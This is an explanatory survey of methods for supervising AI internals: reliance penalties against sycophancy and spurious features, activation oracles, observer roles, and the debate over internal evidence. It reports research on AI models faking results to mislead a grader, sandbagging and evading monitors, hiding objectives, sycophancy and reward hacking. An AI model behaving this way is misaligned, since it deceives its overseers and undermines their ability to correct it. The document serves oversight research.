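The harmfulness experiments trained models to have less of a concept in their text or activations. That is the wrong rule for some concepts. A model that screens résumés will probably represent each applicant's gender, because names, pronouns and club memberships reveal it. The employer needs the model to give a man and a woman with the same qualifications the same score, which it can do while still representing gender. Fel and colleagues distinguish **expression**, how much of a concept is present in a model's activations or output, from **reliance**, how far the model's decision depends on it. For example, to refuse a harmful request, a model has to rely on recognising the harm without expressing any in its answer.

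Someone who reads a résumé and a model's score for it can see that the résumé mentions gender, but not whether the score depends on it. They could change the applicant's gender and run the model again, but they would have to change every trace of gender and nothing else.

### Right for the right reasons

Researchers were trying to control what models rely on before large language models existed. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in patients with pneumonia. Patients with asthma had done well in the training data because hospitals gave them better care. A hospital using the model might have sent them home.

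In their method, a person marks the parts of an input that should be irrelevant to the answer. In simplified form, training then minimises

prediction loss + λ · Σ (A · slope)²

where the sum runs over the parts of the input, A is 1 for marked parts and 0 for the rest, and the slope is how fast the model's output changes when that part changes. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unmarked examples contribute only to the prediction loss, so people can mark as many or as few as they like.

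Ross and colleagues first tried this on tiny images in two classes. In one class, all four corners had the same colour and the three pixels in the top middle all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true, so either rule was enough to tell the classes apart. Networks always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the networks learned the other rule instead. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some.

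Marks could also replace ordinary labels. A network trained to ignore everything except the corners reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, while a network trained without marks needed almost 10,000.

The gains carried over to data on which the shortcut failed. The researchers added a grey patch to images of handwritten digits. The patch's shade indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. Marking the patches as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about the 96% that the same network reached on images without patches. However, the researchers marked the patch in every image, so this result doesn't show that a few marks are enough.

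They also developed a method that needs no marks. They trained one network, then trained a second with a penalty for using the parts of the input that the first had used most. This step can be repeated to get more networks. An expert then only has to choose the network that uses the most appropriate parts of the input. On the digits, the second network already matched the accuracy achieved on images without patches.

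Language proved harder. People usually mark a text by highlighting the words that justify its label, and researchers call these highlighted words a rationale. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) write that learning from rationales had "proven elusive in practice". Their methods improved accuracy by 3% on MultiRC, a reading comprehension test. They found that training a model to match human highlights more closely didn't necessarily make its answers more accurate, and that some highlights leave out information the model needs.

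*UNIREX* (2021) reports that a model can learn from very few human highlights to pick out words that convincingly explain its answers. A model that can do this may still answer new questions incorrectly. Highlighting also takes time that people could spend labelling more examples, so *ER-Test* (2022) proposes comparing the two by how much each improves performance on unfamiliar data for the time spent.

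More recent work uses written explanations. According to *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), training on labels alone improved language models on tasks they hadn't trained on, and adding explanations improved them considerably more, especially the smaller models. But this supervises outputs, because the model learns to produce the explanation as text and may still reach its answer in some other way.

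Marking the input also requires the unwanted concept to be in a particular place, as a grey patch is. Gender can be spread across a whole résumé, and agreement with a user isn't in any one word.

### A penalty on a direction

Fel and colleagues replace the marked parts of the input with a direction in the activations. They call the method reliance shaping, and it minimises

task loss + λ · E[ν(z, v)²]

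Here z is the activation vector at a chosen layer, v is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, ν measures how far the model's output moves when the amount of v in z changes, and E is the average over training examples.

For example, suppose that a résumé screener's z contains two numbers, one for experience (+1 or −1) and one for gender (+1 for a man, −1 for a woman), so v = (0, 1). The score is a·z, where a is a pair of learned weights. Past records contain only experienced men, whom the employer hired, and inexperienced women, whom the employer rejected. The slope of the score along v is a·v, so the penalty is λ(a·v)².

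| Weights a | Experienced man | Inexperienced woman | Experienced woman | (a·v)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

All three screeners fit the records perfectly, so the labels give no reason to prefer one. Adding the penalty selects the first, however small λ is. Fel and colleagues prove that this holds for any linear readout, provided at least one readout that does best on the task ignores the concept. If past employers did hire by gender, such a readout may not exist, and λ then determines how much worse a fit to the records the developer accepts.

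The penalty pushes a·v to zero but does not constrain z·v, the amount of the concept in the activations. The screener can still represent gender, and a probe can still read it. Concept ablation instead removes z·v.

In a deep network, the slope varies between inputs, and there are several ways to measure ν. The simplest is the slope along v. Another, gradient × input, multiplies the slope by z·v. A third, shuffle, replaces z·v with the value from another example and measures how much the output changes. With a linear readout on fixed activations, these all give the same penalty up to a constant factor. If the earlier layers can also learn, gradient × input can reach zero either because the model stops using the concept or because it stops representing it.

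### Birds on the wrong background

Fel and colleagues tested the penalty on their own version of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto landscapes. All 2,066 training images showed either a landbird on land or a waterbird on water, so the task labels could not separate the type of bird from the background. They trained DINOv2, an image model from Meta, to classify the birds, then tested it on both kinds of bird against both backgrounds. With ordinary training, accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 51.6%. With a penalty on the background at the last layer, it was between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how they measured ν.

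They found the background direction from 64 other birds, each pasted onto both backgrounds. They subtracted the average activation for land from the average for water, without using labels for the kind of bird. These 128 images provided information that the 2,066 task labels could not. But half of them show a bird on the wrong background, and the training set had no such images. A developer with these pairs could instead train the classifier to give the same answer to both images of each bird. The methods that Fel and colleagues used for comparison erased the background from the activations, and none used the pairs this way.

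### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The most important test concerns a fault people could not have found by reading the training data. Sycophantic models tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced one form of sycophancy through the training of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions the model had answered correctly and challenged each answer with one of 11 objections, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it.

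The preference data contained no obvious cause. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact. The model did not give up a correct answer in any of those 11.

Blank and colleagues traced this to the models that had written the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO trains a model towards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and this apparently includes traces of sycophancy in answers that look neutral.

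Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers produced 0.6%. The researchers then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers, the models that write the answers. They found that

ln(sycophancy of preferred teacher / sycophancy of rejected teacher)

explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Training on the preferred answers alone, with nothing to contrast them with, caused less than half of the increase.

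A labeller who reads individual pairs can do little about a signal like this. When Fel and colleagues had a language model judge the answers, it marked fewer than 1% as sycophantic, and more of these had been rejected than preferred.

The penalty applies to the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. DPO trains the model to increase this margin on every pair, and the penalty discourages it from using the sycophancy direction to do so.

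In the run they describe most fully, the researchers found the direction using 4,706 conversations in which the model first answered correctly and was then challenged. The model gave in in 2,217 of them and kept its answer in 2,489. A program could label these from the answer key, so nobody had to read them. The conversations covered only 280 different questions, with 17 challenges. The researchers averaged the activations over each final reply, after layer 17 of 32, and subtracted one group's average from the other's. They then trained the model on 124,942 preference pairs and recalculated the direction from the same conversations every ten updates.

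They compared the following methods on the 7-billion-parameter model. A successful method would keep sycophancy at its pre-DPO level and preserve DPO's improvement in the model's average score on six general benchmarks.

| Method | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Made smaller updates | Less sycophancy, but less gained from DPO |
| Data filtering | Removed the pairs that a sycophancy probe scored highest | Little better than a lower learning rate |
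| Reward shaping | Penalised individual answers with high probe scores | Little better than a lower learning rate |
| Inoculation prompting | Asked for the behaviour during training, then dropped the request | Little better than a lower learning rate |
| Preventative steering | Added the direction to the activations during training | Moderate success |
| Reliance penalty, shuffle | Penalised the effect of swapping z·v between examples | Similar to the failed methods |
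| Reliance penalty, gradient × input | Penalised slope times z·v | Sycophancy near its level before DPO, benchmarks near those of ordinary DPO |

Blank and colleagues found that the successful penalty prevented most of a rise of about 20 percentage points. Fel and colleagues also got good results with a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, after trying only a few values of λ between 0.1 and 1. The result for the largest model is the least certain, because DPO had made it only slightly more sycophantic. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the models tested so far are roughly 1/300th the size of the leading systems.

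This is better evidence for supervising internals than most of the experiments with probes, because methods that judged individual examples failed on the same data. But the comparison leaves out two simpler remedies. A developer could choose different teachers. The original preference answers for Tülu 3, a related model, came from a mixture of models, and Blank and colleagues found that DPO on them slightly reduced sycophancy. DPO on answers from the two Qwen models more than doubled it. The developer could also turn the 4,706 labelled conversations into preference pairs that favour keeping a correct answer. This output-based method would use the same labels and might work just as well.

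The measure of sycophancy is also narrow. It counts only cases where the model's first answer was right, so a model that never accepts correction would get a perfect score. The direction came from the same kind of conversation as the test, a multiple-choice question followed by an objection. Blank and colleagues distinguish this sort of agreement from excessive flattery, which the experiment did not measure.

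### Finding the right direction

The choice of direction limits how well the penalty can work. In a version of the Waterbirds test where the image model stayed fixed, penalising the direction given by the difference between averages led to a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for a probe's direction.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that an activation contains the two numbers

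z = (c + n, n)

where c is the unwanted concept and n is unrelated noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves c. Its direction is (1, −1). But when c changes, only the first number changes, so the concept's own direction is (1, 0), which is also what the difference between averages gives. Now take a readout with weights a = (0.5, 0.5). Its slope along the probe's direction is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so a penalty on that direction has no effect. Yet its score is 0.5c + n, which still depends on the concept. A penalty on (1, 0) would catch this.

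The difference between averages can also capture concepts other than the unwanted one. If the men in a set of example résumés also had more experience than the women, the direction would mix gender with experience, and the penalty would discourage the screener from using either. The two groups of examples therefore have to differ, on average, only in the unwanted concept. The Waterbirds pairs meet this condition exactly, but few real datasets will.

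Directions are also hard to check by reading, which is how Marks and colleagues checked the features in SHIFT. Fel and colleagues looked at the words in the preference data that scored highest on several sycophancy directions, and found that they resembled those for a random direction. Automatic descriptions mostly mentioned formatting and sentence boundaries. A reviewer who relied on reading might therefore have rejected a direction that worked for steering. The best direction could move the share of answers that changed after a challenge anywhere from 0% to 90%, while a random direction lowered it only to 43%.

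Penalising one direction is sometimes not enough. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, using 1,152 images in which every patient with the condition also had a drain, the usual treatment. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% when the training set was balanced. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then picked out the features unrelated to the disease from 120 sparse-autoencoder features, including features for drains, electrode leads and text printed on the images. Penalising several directions built from these features matched or beat balanced training in some cases.

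Nobody supplied drain labels for those directions, but the researchers chose the settings using 100 labelled patients, including some with the combinations missing from training. An overseer in the hard version of Marks's problem wouldn't have such patients. Each test group also had 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

The direction can also move during training. When Fel and colleagues kept the background direction fixed in the Waterbirds test, DINOv2 began to represent the background along a different one. Recalculating the direction every 50 updates raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to about 95%. Recalculation needs no new labels as long as the old ones still apply. In the sycophancy experiment, the labels recorded the model's behavior before DPO, and the researchers assumed the same replies would still represent giving in and standing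 firm as the model changed.

### Choosing the layer

The penalty also has to act at a layer where the concept affects the decision through the chosen direction, because it doesn't measure effects that pass through other directions at that layer. In the Waterbirds test, penalties at a middle layer gave worst-group accuracies between 85.9% and 93.8%, lower than at the last layer. Choosing a layer may be harder for sycophancy, since *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) argues that models represent such complex concepts across many layers.

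To see where the penalty had changed the 7-billion-parameter model, Fel and colleagues copied layers from the penalised model into the one trained with ordinary DPO. Copying five neighbouring layers that ended at or just after the penalised layer reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy and kept average benchmark accuracy within 0.6 points of ordinary DPO. Copying any single layer after the penalised one reproduced none of the reduction.

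The penalty seems to have changed what earlier layers write into the activations. If it had taught later layers to ignore sycophancy, one would expect the opposite result. Gradient × input allows this because it includes z·v, which the earlier layers control. The earlier layers hadn't erased the concept, since a new probe could still perfectly distinguish giving in from standing firm. But the successful penalty may have worked partly by changing how the model represents sycophancy, and not only how much it relies on it. A developer can prevent the change in representation by blocking the gradient through z·v. In the Waterbirds test, this left the background as easy to read as after ordinary training.

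## Training a model to answer questions about its own behaviour

Each probe or direction in the earlier experiments measured one property chosen in advance, such as whether an answer was deceptive. Researchers have also tried to let people ask any question about a model's internals in plain language. One approach trains a separate decoder to answer the question using some of the model's activations. Another adds a role to the conversation, the observer, in which the model itself answers questions about what the assistant did or will do. Both approaches need many training examples, but nearly all of them come from existing text, public datasets and other models.

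### Decoders that read activations

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations, usually starting from a copy of that model. In the version that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe in *Activation Oracles*, the prompt contains a placeholder for each activation vector and then the question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add the studied model's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

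new h = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here |h| is the length of h. The added vector has the direction of v and the length of h, so activations from different layers are added at the same scale. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), h has length 5, so the added vector is (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9).

The oracle learned from about a million examples. In roughly 600,000 of them, it had to predict the words just before or after the text that produced the activations, so the text supplied the answer. The rest were questions about instructions given to the model and yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets.

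Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models hinted at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals, although it had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Across three kinds of secret, it beat all the earlier internal methods, but on one kind it did worse than the best method that used only the models' outputs.

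Natural language autoencoders need no questions and answers for their main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both models are trained with reinforcement learning to make the rebuilt activation closer to the original. The researchers report that the descriptions became more informative during training. The descriptions have to contain information about the activation, but some details could still be false if the second model learned to ignore them.

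### Invented answers and restated text

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle often guesses wrong and was not trained to express uncertainty. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the published oracles on safety-related tasks. A language model judged 49.4% of the oracle's answers about reasoning problems to be vague or generic. They also asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems before the model had written them. "10" and "12" came up for every problem, including those with true answers of 138 and −8369.

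Even a correct answer may reveal little about the model's internals. Much of an oracle's training involves neighbouring words, so it can reconstruct the text behind the activations and answer from that, as anyone reading the text could. Researchers call this text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds that on some tasks, descriptions of activations contain only information that a model could get from the original input.

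To rule out text inversion, Jakkli and colleagues tested the oracle on identical phrases with different reasoning behind them. They gave a model some problems with all the necessary information and others with a piece missing, then found neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in its reasoning on both. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and never identified the missing information. But it did detect something that wasn't in the text when the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate. A language model that read the output noticed no change.

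The evidence on sycophancy is harder to interpret. Jakkli and colleagues' oracle had an AUROC of 0.60 at telling answers swayed by the user's preference from answers that weren't. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute such poor results largely to oracles that answer "No" by default. In their test, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50 but its AUROC was 0.83, because it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases. A default of "No" can't explain Jakkli and colleagues' result, which was already an AUROC, but that result came from only 20 prompts.

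Bauer and colleagues also improved the training. They had a language model split the studied model's reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The new oracles were less vague but still hallucinated often. On the secret-word test, the researchers asked each question ten times and kept only answers that at least eight attempts agreed on. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left answers for only 19.4% of the cases.

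Oracles trained for particular tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. An oracle is therefore most useful for questions that have no probe, but its answers to those questions are also the hardest to check. A negative answer is also weak evidence that a concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that activations can contain a concept that the oracle can't put into words.

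### An observer that shares the assistant's weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds two roles to Qwen3.6-27B, one for questions and one for an observer that answers them. The observer uses the same network as the assistant and works from the whole conversation, whereas a decoder works only from the activations that someone selects for it. Researchers can question the observer before or after the assistant answers, and the assistant never receives these exchanges.

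They first trained the observer on two kinds of example, with 24,950 of each:

- **Predicted behaviour.** The assistant answered a prompt five times. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, then wrote questions whose answers held for at least four of the five responses, such as how the response would begin. The observer had to answer from the prompt alone.
- **Hidden traits.** The researchers secretly instructed the assistant to show a trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator. Haiku wrote a question and an answer about each response, for instance on whether it had followed the user's request. The observer had to answer without access to the secret instruction.

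The next stage used reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before answering. In one task, it had to pick the description of the assistant's future answer from a list that also described four other models' answers to the same prompt. In the other, it had to predict what would happen if someone edited the prompt, for example by deleting a paragraph. The researchers made the edit, sampled ten new answers and had another model count how many showed a particular behaviour. The reward was

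1 − (p − y)²

where p is the observer's predicted share and y is the measured one. For k out of ten answers, they set y to (k + 0.5)/11, so that ten samples never counted as proof of 0% or 100%. If two answers showed the behaviour, y would be about 0.23, so a prediction of 30% would earn 0.99 and one of 90% would earn 0.55.

Training also changes the assistant, because the two roles share parameters. The researchers therefore alternated this training with on-policy distillation, in which the model answers ordinary prompts as the assistant and training moves its probabilities for each token back towards the original model's. The assistant's scores on general benchmarks changed by at most 5.6 percentage points, with no consistent decline.

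Nobody labelled examples by hand. The researchers chose the kinds of question and wrote Haiku's instructions, Haiku wrote the questions and answers, and the assistant's sampled behaviour determined which answers were correct. In 15.2% of the hidden-trait examples, Haiku's answer mistakenly quoted a different response to the same prompt, and the researchers left these examples in. The labels describe only outputs, but the method counts as oversight of internals because the observer answers using the network that produces those outputs.

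### Results on five tests

None of the five tests resembled the training examples closely, and their labels came mostly from comparing the assistant's answers under different conditions:

- **Sycophancy.** The assistant judged whether the writer of a Reddit post was in the wrong, after the user had given an opinion. The observer had to say whether the assistant would have answered differently without that opinion.
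- **Lies under harmful pressure.** The user claimed to be designing a weapon, then asked a multiple-choice science question. An answer counted as a lie if it differed from the one the assistant normally gave.
- **Reward hacking.** The assistant worked on coding tasks whose tests no valid solution could pass. The observer had to decide whether its next action should go ahead.
- **WeirdChat.** The assistant sometimes claimed to be human or to have run code that it hadn't run.
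- **Value leakage.** The assistant estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The observer had to predict how its estimates would shift if, say, a high one meant a donation to a bad cause.

The observer's average AUROC was 0.907. Fine-tuning the assistant on general examples of honesty and then asking it directly gave 0.864, GLM-5.3 reading the transcript gave 0.828, and an activation oracle gave 0.796. Asking the original assistant gave 0.776. Training the assistant on the same questions as the observer, but without a separate role, gave 0.877, so most of the observer's improvement over the original assistant came from the training data and less from the new role.

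The table compares the observer with two larger models trained on the observer's data and with the honesty-trained assistant, which this time is also prompted to disclose its intentions.

| Test | Cases | Observer | Honesty training and prompt | Inkling-Small | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,500 | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.615 | 0.607 |
| Lies under harmful pressure | 146 | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.851 | 0.647 |
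| Reward hacking | 40 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.550 | 0.775 |
| WeirdChat | 400 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| Value leakage | 262 | 0.890 | 0.767 | 0.673 | 0.645 |
| Average | | 0.907 | 0.884 | 0.663 | 0.647 |

The added prompt almost halved the observer's lead over honesty training. The researchers left it out of their main comparison because they hadn't tuned prompts for the other methods. With the prompt, the observer leads only on the value-leakage test, and the two methods are about equal on the other four. The value-leakage cases all derive from nine estimation questions. They also require predicting how the assistant would behave, which only the observer had practised.

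The reward-hacking scores are the least certain because they come from only 20 hacks and 20 legitimate actions, which make 400 pairs. One hack that scores below every legitimate action lowers the AUROC by 0.05. The observer's lead of 0.02 on this test amounts to eight pairs.

These scores come from the probabilities the observer gives to each possible answer when it replies immediately. It did worse when it reasoned first and then stated a probability, even though this stage was meant to teach that reasoning. In that format, its average AUROC was 0.719 before reinforcement learning and 0.823 afterwards, about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822, while its reasoning grew from about 600 to 1,700 tokens. The researchers suspect that a stated percentage is simply a coarser score than the model's own probabilities.

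### Whether shared weights explain the advantage

Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super learned from the same examples about Qwen but had different weights. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* gives their averages as 0.684 and 0.647, although the best average in its detailed results for Inkling-Small is 0.663. The researchers conclude that the observer benefits from privileged access, meaning access to information about the assistant that an outside model can't get from the transcript.

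The comparison is weaker evidence for this than the size of the gap suggests. Both outside models did little better than guessing on WeirdChat, where GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 with no special training. A reader can notice that a chatbot has claimed to be human without access to Qwen's weights, so the training or the question format probably suited the two models badly. The researchers had to adapt the roles and the scoring for Inkling-Small, and they don't report how well either model did before training. Inkling-Small also beat the observer on lies under harmful pressure.

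The tests for sycophancy and value leakage give better evidence, because the transcript often contains little information. An answer may be just the word "Yes", for example. The observer beat both outside models by a wide margin on these tests. In a further test on 489 questions, the models had to predict features of an answer from the prompt alone. The activation oracle got 71% right, the observer 63% and GLM-5.3 48%. The oracle had an advantage because a fifth of its training involved predicting the model's responses, but the observer's lead over GLM-5.3 is consistent with a benefit from shared weights.

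That benefit could still arise because the observer reads what the assistant is computing in a particular conversation, or just because it is good at predicting how a model like itself tends to behave. The researchers leave this question open. Training GLM-5.3 on the observer's data would give a fairer comparison with an outside model. Steering the assistant without visibly changing its text, as in the pirate test, would show whether the observer can detect an internal change that it couldn't predict from the assistant's usual behaviour.

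### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

The training labels described the original assistant, so they could become outdated as training changed it. On 120 training prompts, only 70% of the predicted-behaviour labels and 34% of the hidden-trait labels matched the trained assistant's new answers. The 34% figure overstates the change, because many hidden-trait labels described details of a single response and might not have matched a new one from the original model either. The observer's average AUROC on the trained assistant was still 0.899, almost as high as before.

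Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. To find the correct explanations, they ran the original model with and without that part. They used these explanations as fixed labels throughout training, and used a KL penalty to keep the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones.

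The model's answers changed anyway, so some of the labels became false. Where the old label and the model's new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals. The researchers call this introspective coupling. To check that the new behaviour wasn't just easier to explain, they trained a copy of the original model on explanations of that behaviour. The copy matched 78.5% of these explanations, compared with about 88% for the model explaining itself.

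Without the KL penalty, the effect reversed, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. Guo and colleagues think coupling requires the labels to agree with the model's current behaviour often enough during training. When they randomly corrupted some of the labels, coupling appeared only if at least 70% were right. But labels from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, also produced coupling, although the explanations were less accurate. So the 70% threshold doesn't apply to every kind of error. An experiment with different learning rates also produced results that didn't fit the hypothesis.

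The model could also explain behaviour it had learned from other data. The researchers taught it to answer nonsense questions without giving it explanations of those answers. It then explained its behaviour correctly on 90.5% of the questions it had trained on and 79.8% of new ones. If this holds more widely, developers could collect explanation labels once and still get useful reports after further training. So far, each model has learned only one type of explanation, in a fixed format.

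Observer training also seemed to make the assistant easier for other methods to monitor. The average AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.892 for asking the assistant directly, and from 0.796 to 0.849 for activation oracles. But the researchers generated new test cases from the trained assistant and dropped those where its behaviour was inconsistent. Nearly half of the dilemmas on which the original assistant had been sycophantic no longer gave a clear result, so the remaining cases may have been easier.

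An observer that shares weights with its assistant could also share its faults. The post *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe...* reports that oracles trained from models with an unusual behaviour rarely identified that behaviour, even though they were separate from the models they examined. An observer is even closer to its assistant, and the researchers who built it haven't tested it on models with hidden goals. They advise developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, since the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

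## What internal evidence adds to evidence from outputs

No one knows whether the observer would still outperform outside monitors on a model with a hidden goal. But researchers have tested other internal tools on such models, by training a secret into a model and letting people or AI agents look for it. These audits bear on a broader disagreement about how much internals add to what people can learn from a model's words and actions.

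### The case for looking inside

Some misbehaviour may never show up in tests. Suppose a model would act against its developers only once it was sure nobody was testing it. It might wait for evidence that no tester could fake, such as the factors of a number too large for any present computer to factorise. On every input developers can construct, it gives the same answers as a well-behaved model, so this is another case of the problem of behaviourally identical classifiers. But the model has to keep checking whether the evidence has arrived, and a well-behaved model has no reason to do that. A tool that reads activations might therefore distinguish the two models.

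Many current models also reason in writing before they answer, and developers monitor this reasoning, known as the chain of thought. This reasoning may be getting less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded detection on sabotage tasks too.

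These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide. In its other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning concealed in unrelated text, so it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI still calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, which could include better tests of behaviour as well as methods that read activations.

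Activations may reveal that a model suspects a test when its written reasoning doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 using their autoencoder, which describes activations in words. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any of them referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

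Counting any one of 50 tokens makes this measure sensitive to rare mistakes. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the mistakes were independent, the rule would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

of transcripts. The method can also miss suspicion that is in plain view. On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the written reasoning expressed suspicion more often than the descriptions did, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. The researchers recommend the measure only for comparing one set of conditions with another.

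### Objections and replies

Some interpretability researchers argue against using internals for faults that are easy to see in behaviour. If developers can provoke and recognise a fault, they can label examples and train the model to stop, and ordinary training is very good at this. For instance, developers could have trained the model directly on the labelled conversations used to find the sycophancy direction.

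On this view, internals are worth trying only when people can't judge the output or can't get the inputs that would expose the fault. The inputs may be hard to get if, for example, every X-ray showing pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy one from another. A classifier may then learn to recognise the hospital instead of pneumonia, and getting better data might require moving sick patients between hospitals. Even then, trying harder to get the data is often simpler than using internals.

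This seems right as a default, and it explains why text-based methods rivalled so many probes in the earlier experiments. But it depends on developers being able to provoke the fault wherever it matters. The model that wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024 had a fault that was easy to recognise, yet standard safety training did not remove it.

A different objection is that internal evidence alone may not persuade the people who have to act on it. Suppose a tool indicates that an action will have terrible consequences and that this is no accident, but people can't see how the action would cause those consequences, even after an explanation. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that this wouldn't persuade the relevant people to take strong and expensive measures, such as withdrawing the model, however well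 researchers had tested the tool. The evidence would have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

Redwood Research still sees several uses for internal evidence. It can lead auditors to an input on which the model does something plainly wrong, although a hard enough search might make any model look bad. It can also support one interpretation of behaviour already observed. For example, Anthropic told its model Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without using macros. The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of its activations referred to the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The script alone is suspicious, and the descriptions make it less likely that the model made an innocent mistake.

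Internal evidence could also justify small precautions by employees who already trust the tool, or trigger a commitment a company had made beforehand. Such a commitment is probably the best reply to Redwood's objection, because people would decide how much to trust the tool before anyone had a valuable model to lose. To decide this sensibly, they would need to know how often the tool is wrong.

Interpretability may also be too unreliable to rule out deception. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, so their dictionaries may lack an important feature. Models also seem to contain many messy special-case rules alongside cleaner structure, and nobody knows how much of a model people would have to understand to conclude that it contains no deception. Barez and colleagues are unsure whether current methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

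Tests of behaviour have much the same weakness, since failing to find a bad output doesn't prove there are none. An unreliable tool can still help if its mistakes differ from those of the other tools. Suppose a text monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and a probe misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of dangerous actions get past both. But if the probe misses everything the text monitor misses, the two together still miss 10%, and the probe adds nothing except false alarms. The probe's overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to report how many of the text monitor's misses the probe catches.

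### An auditing game with a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model without telling them what was wrong with it. The model had been trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and answers that don't recommend doctors. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this. The teams had to discover that the objective behind its odd behaviour was to exploit the reward model's errors.

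Three of the four teams succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, tried to trick the model into revealing itself, and searched the data. The fourth team could only query the model and had no training data, so its failure doesn't show which kind of access mattered. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, access to outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

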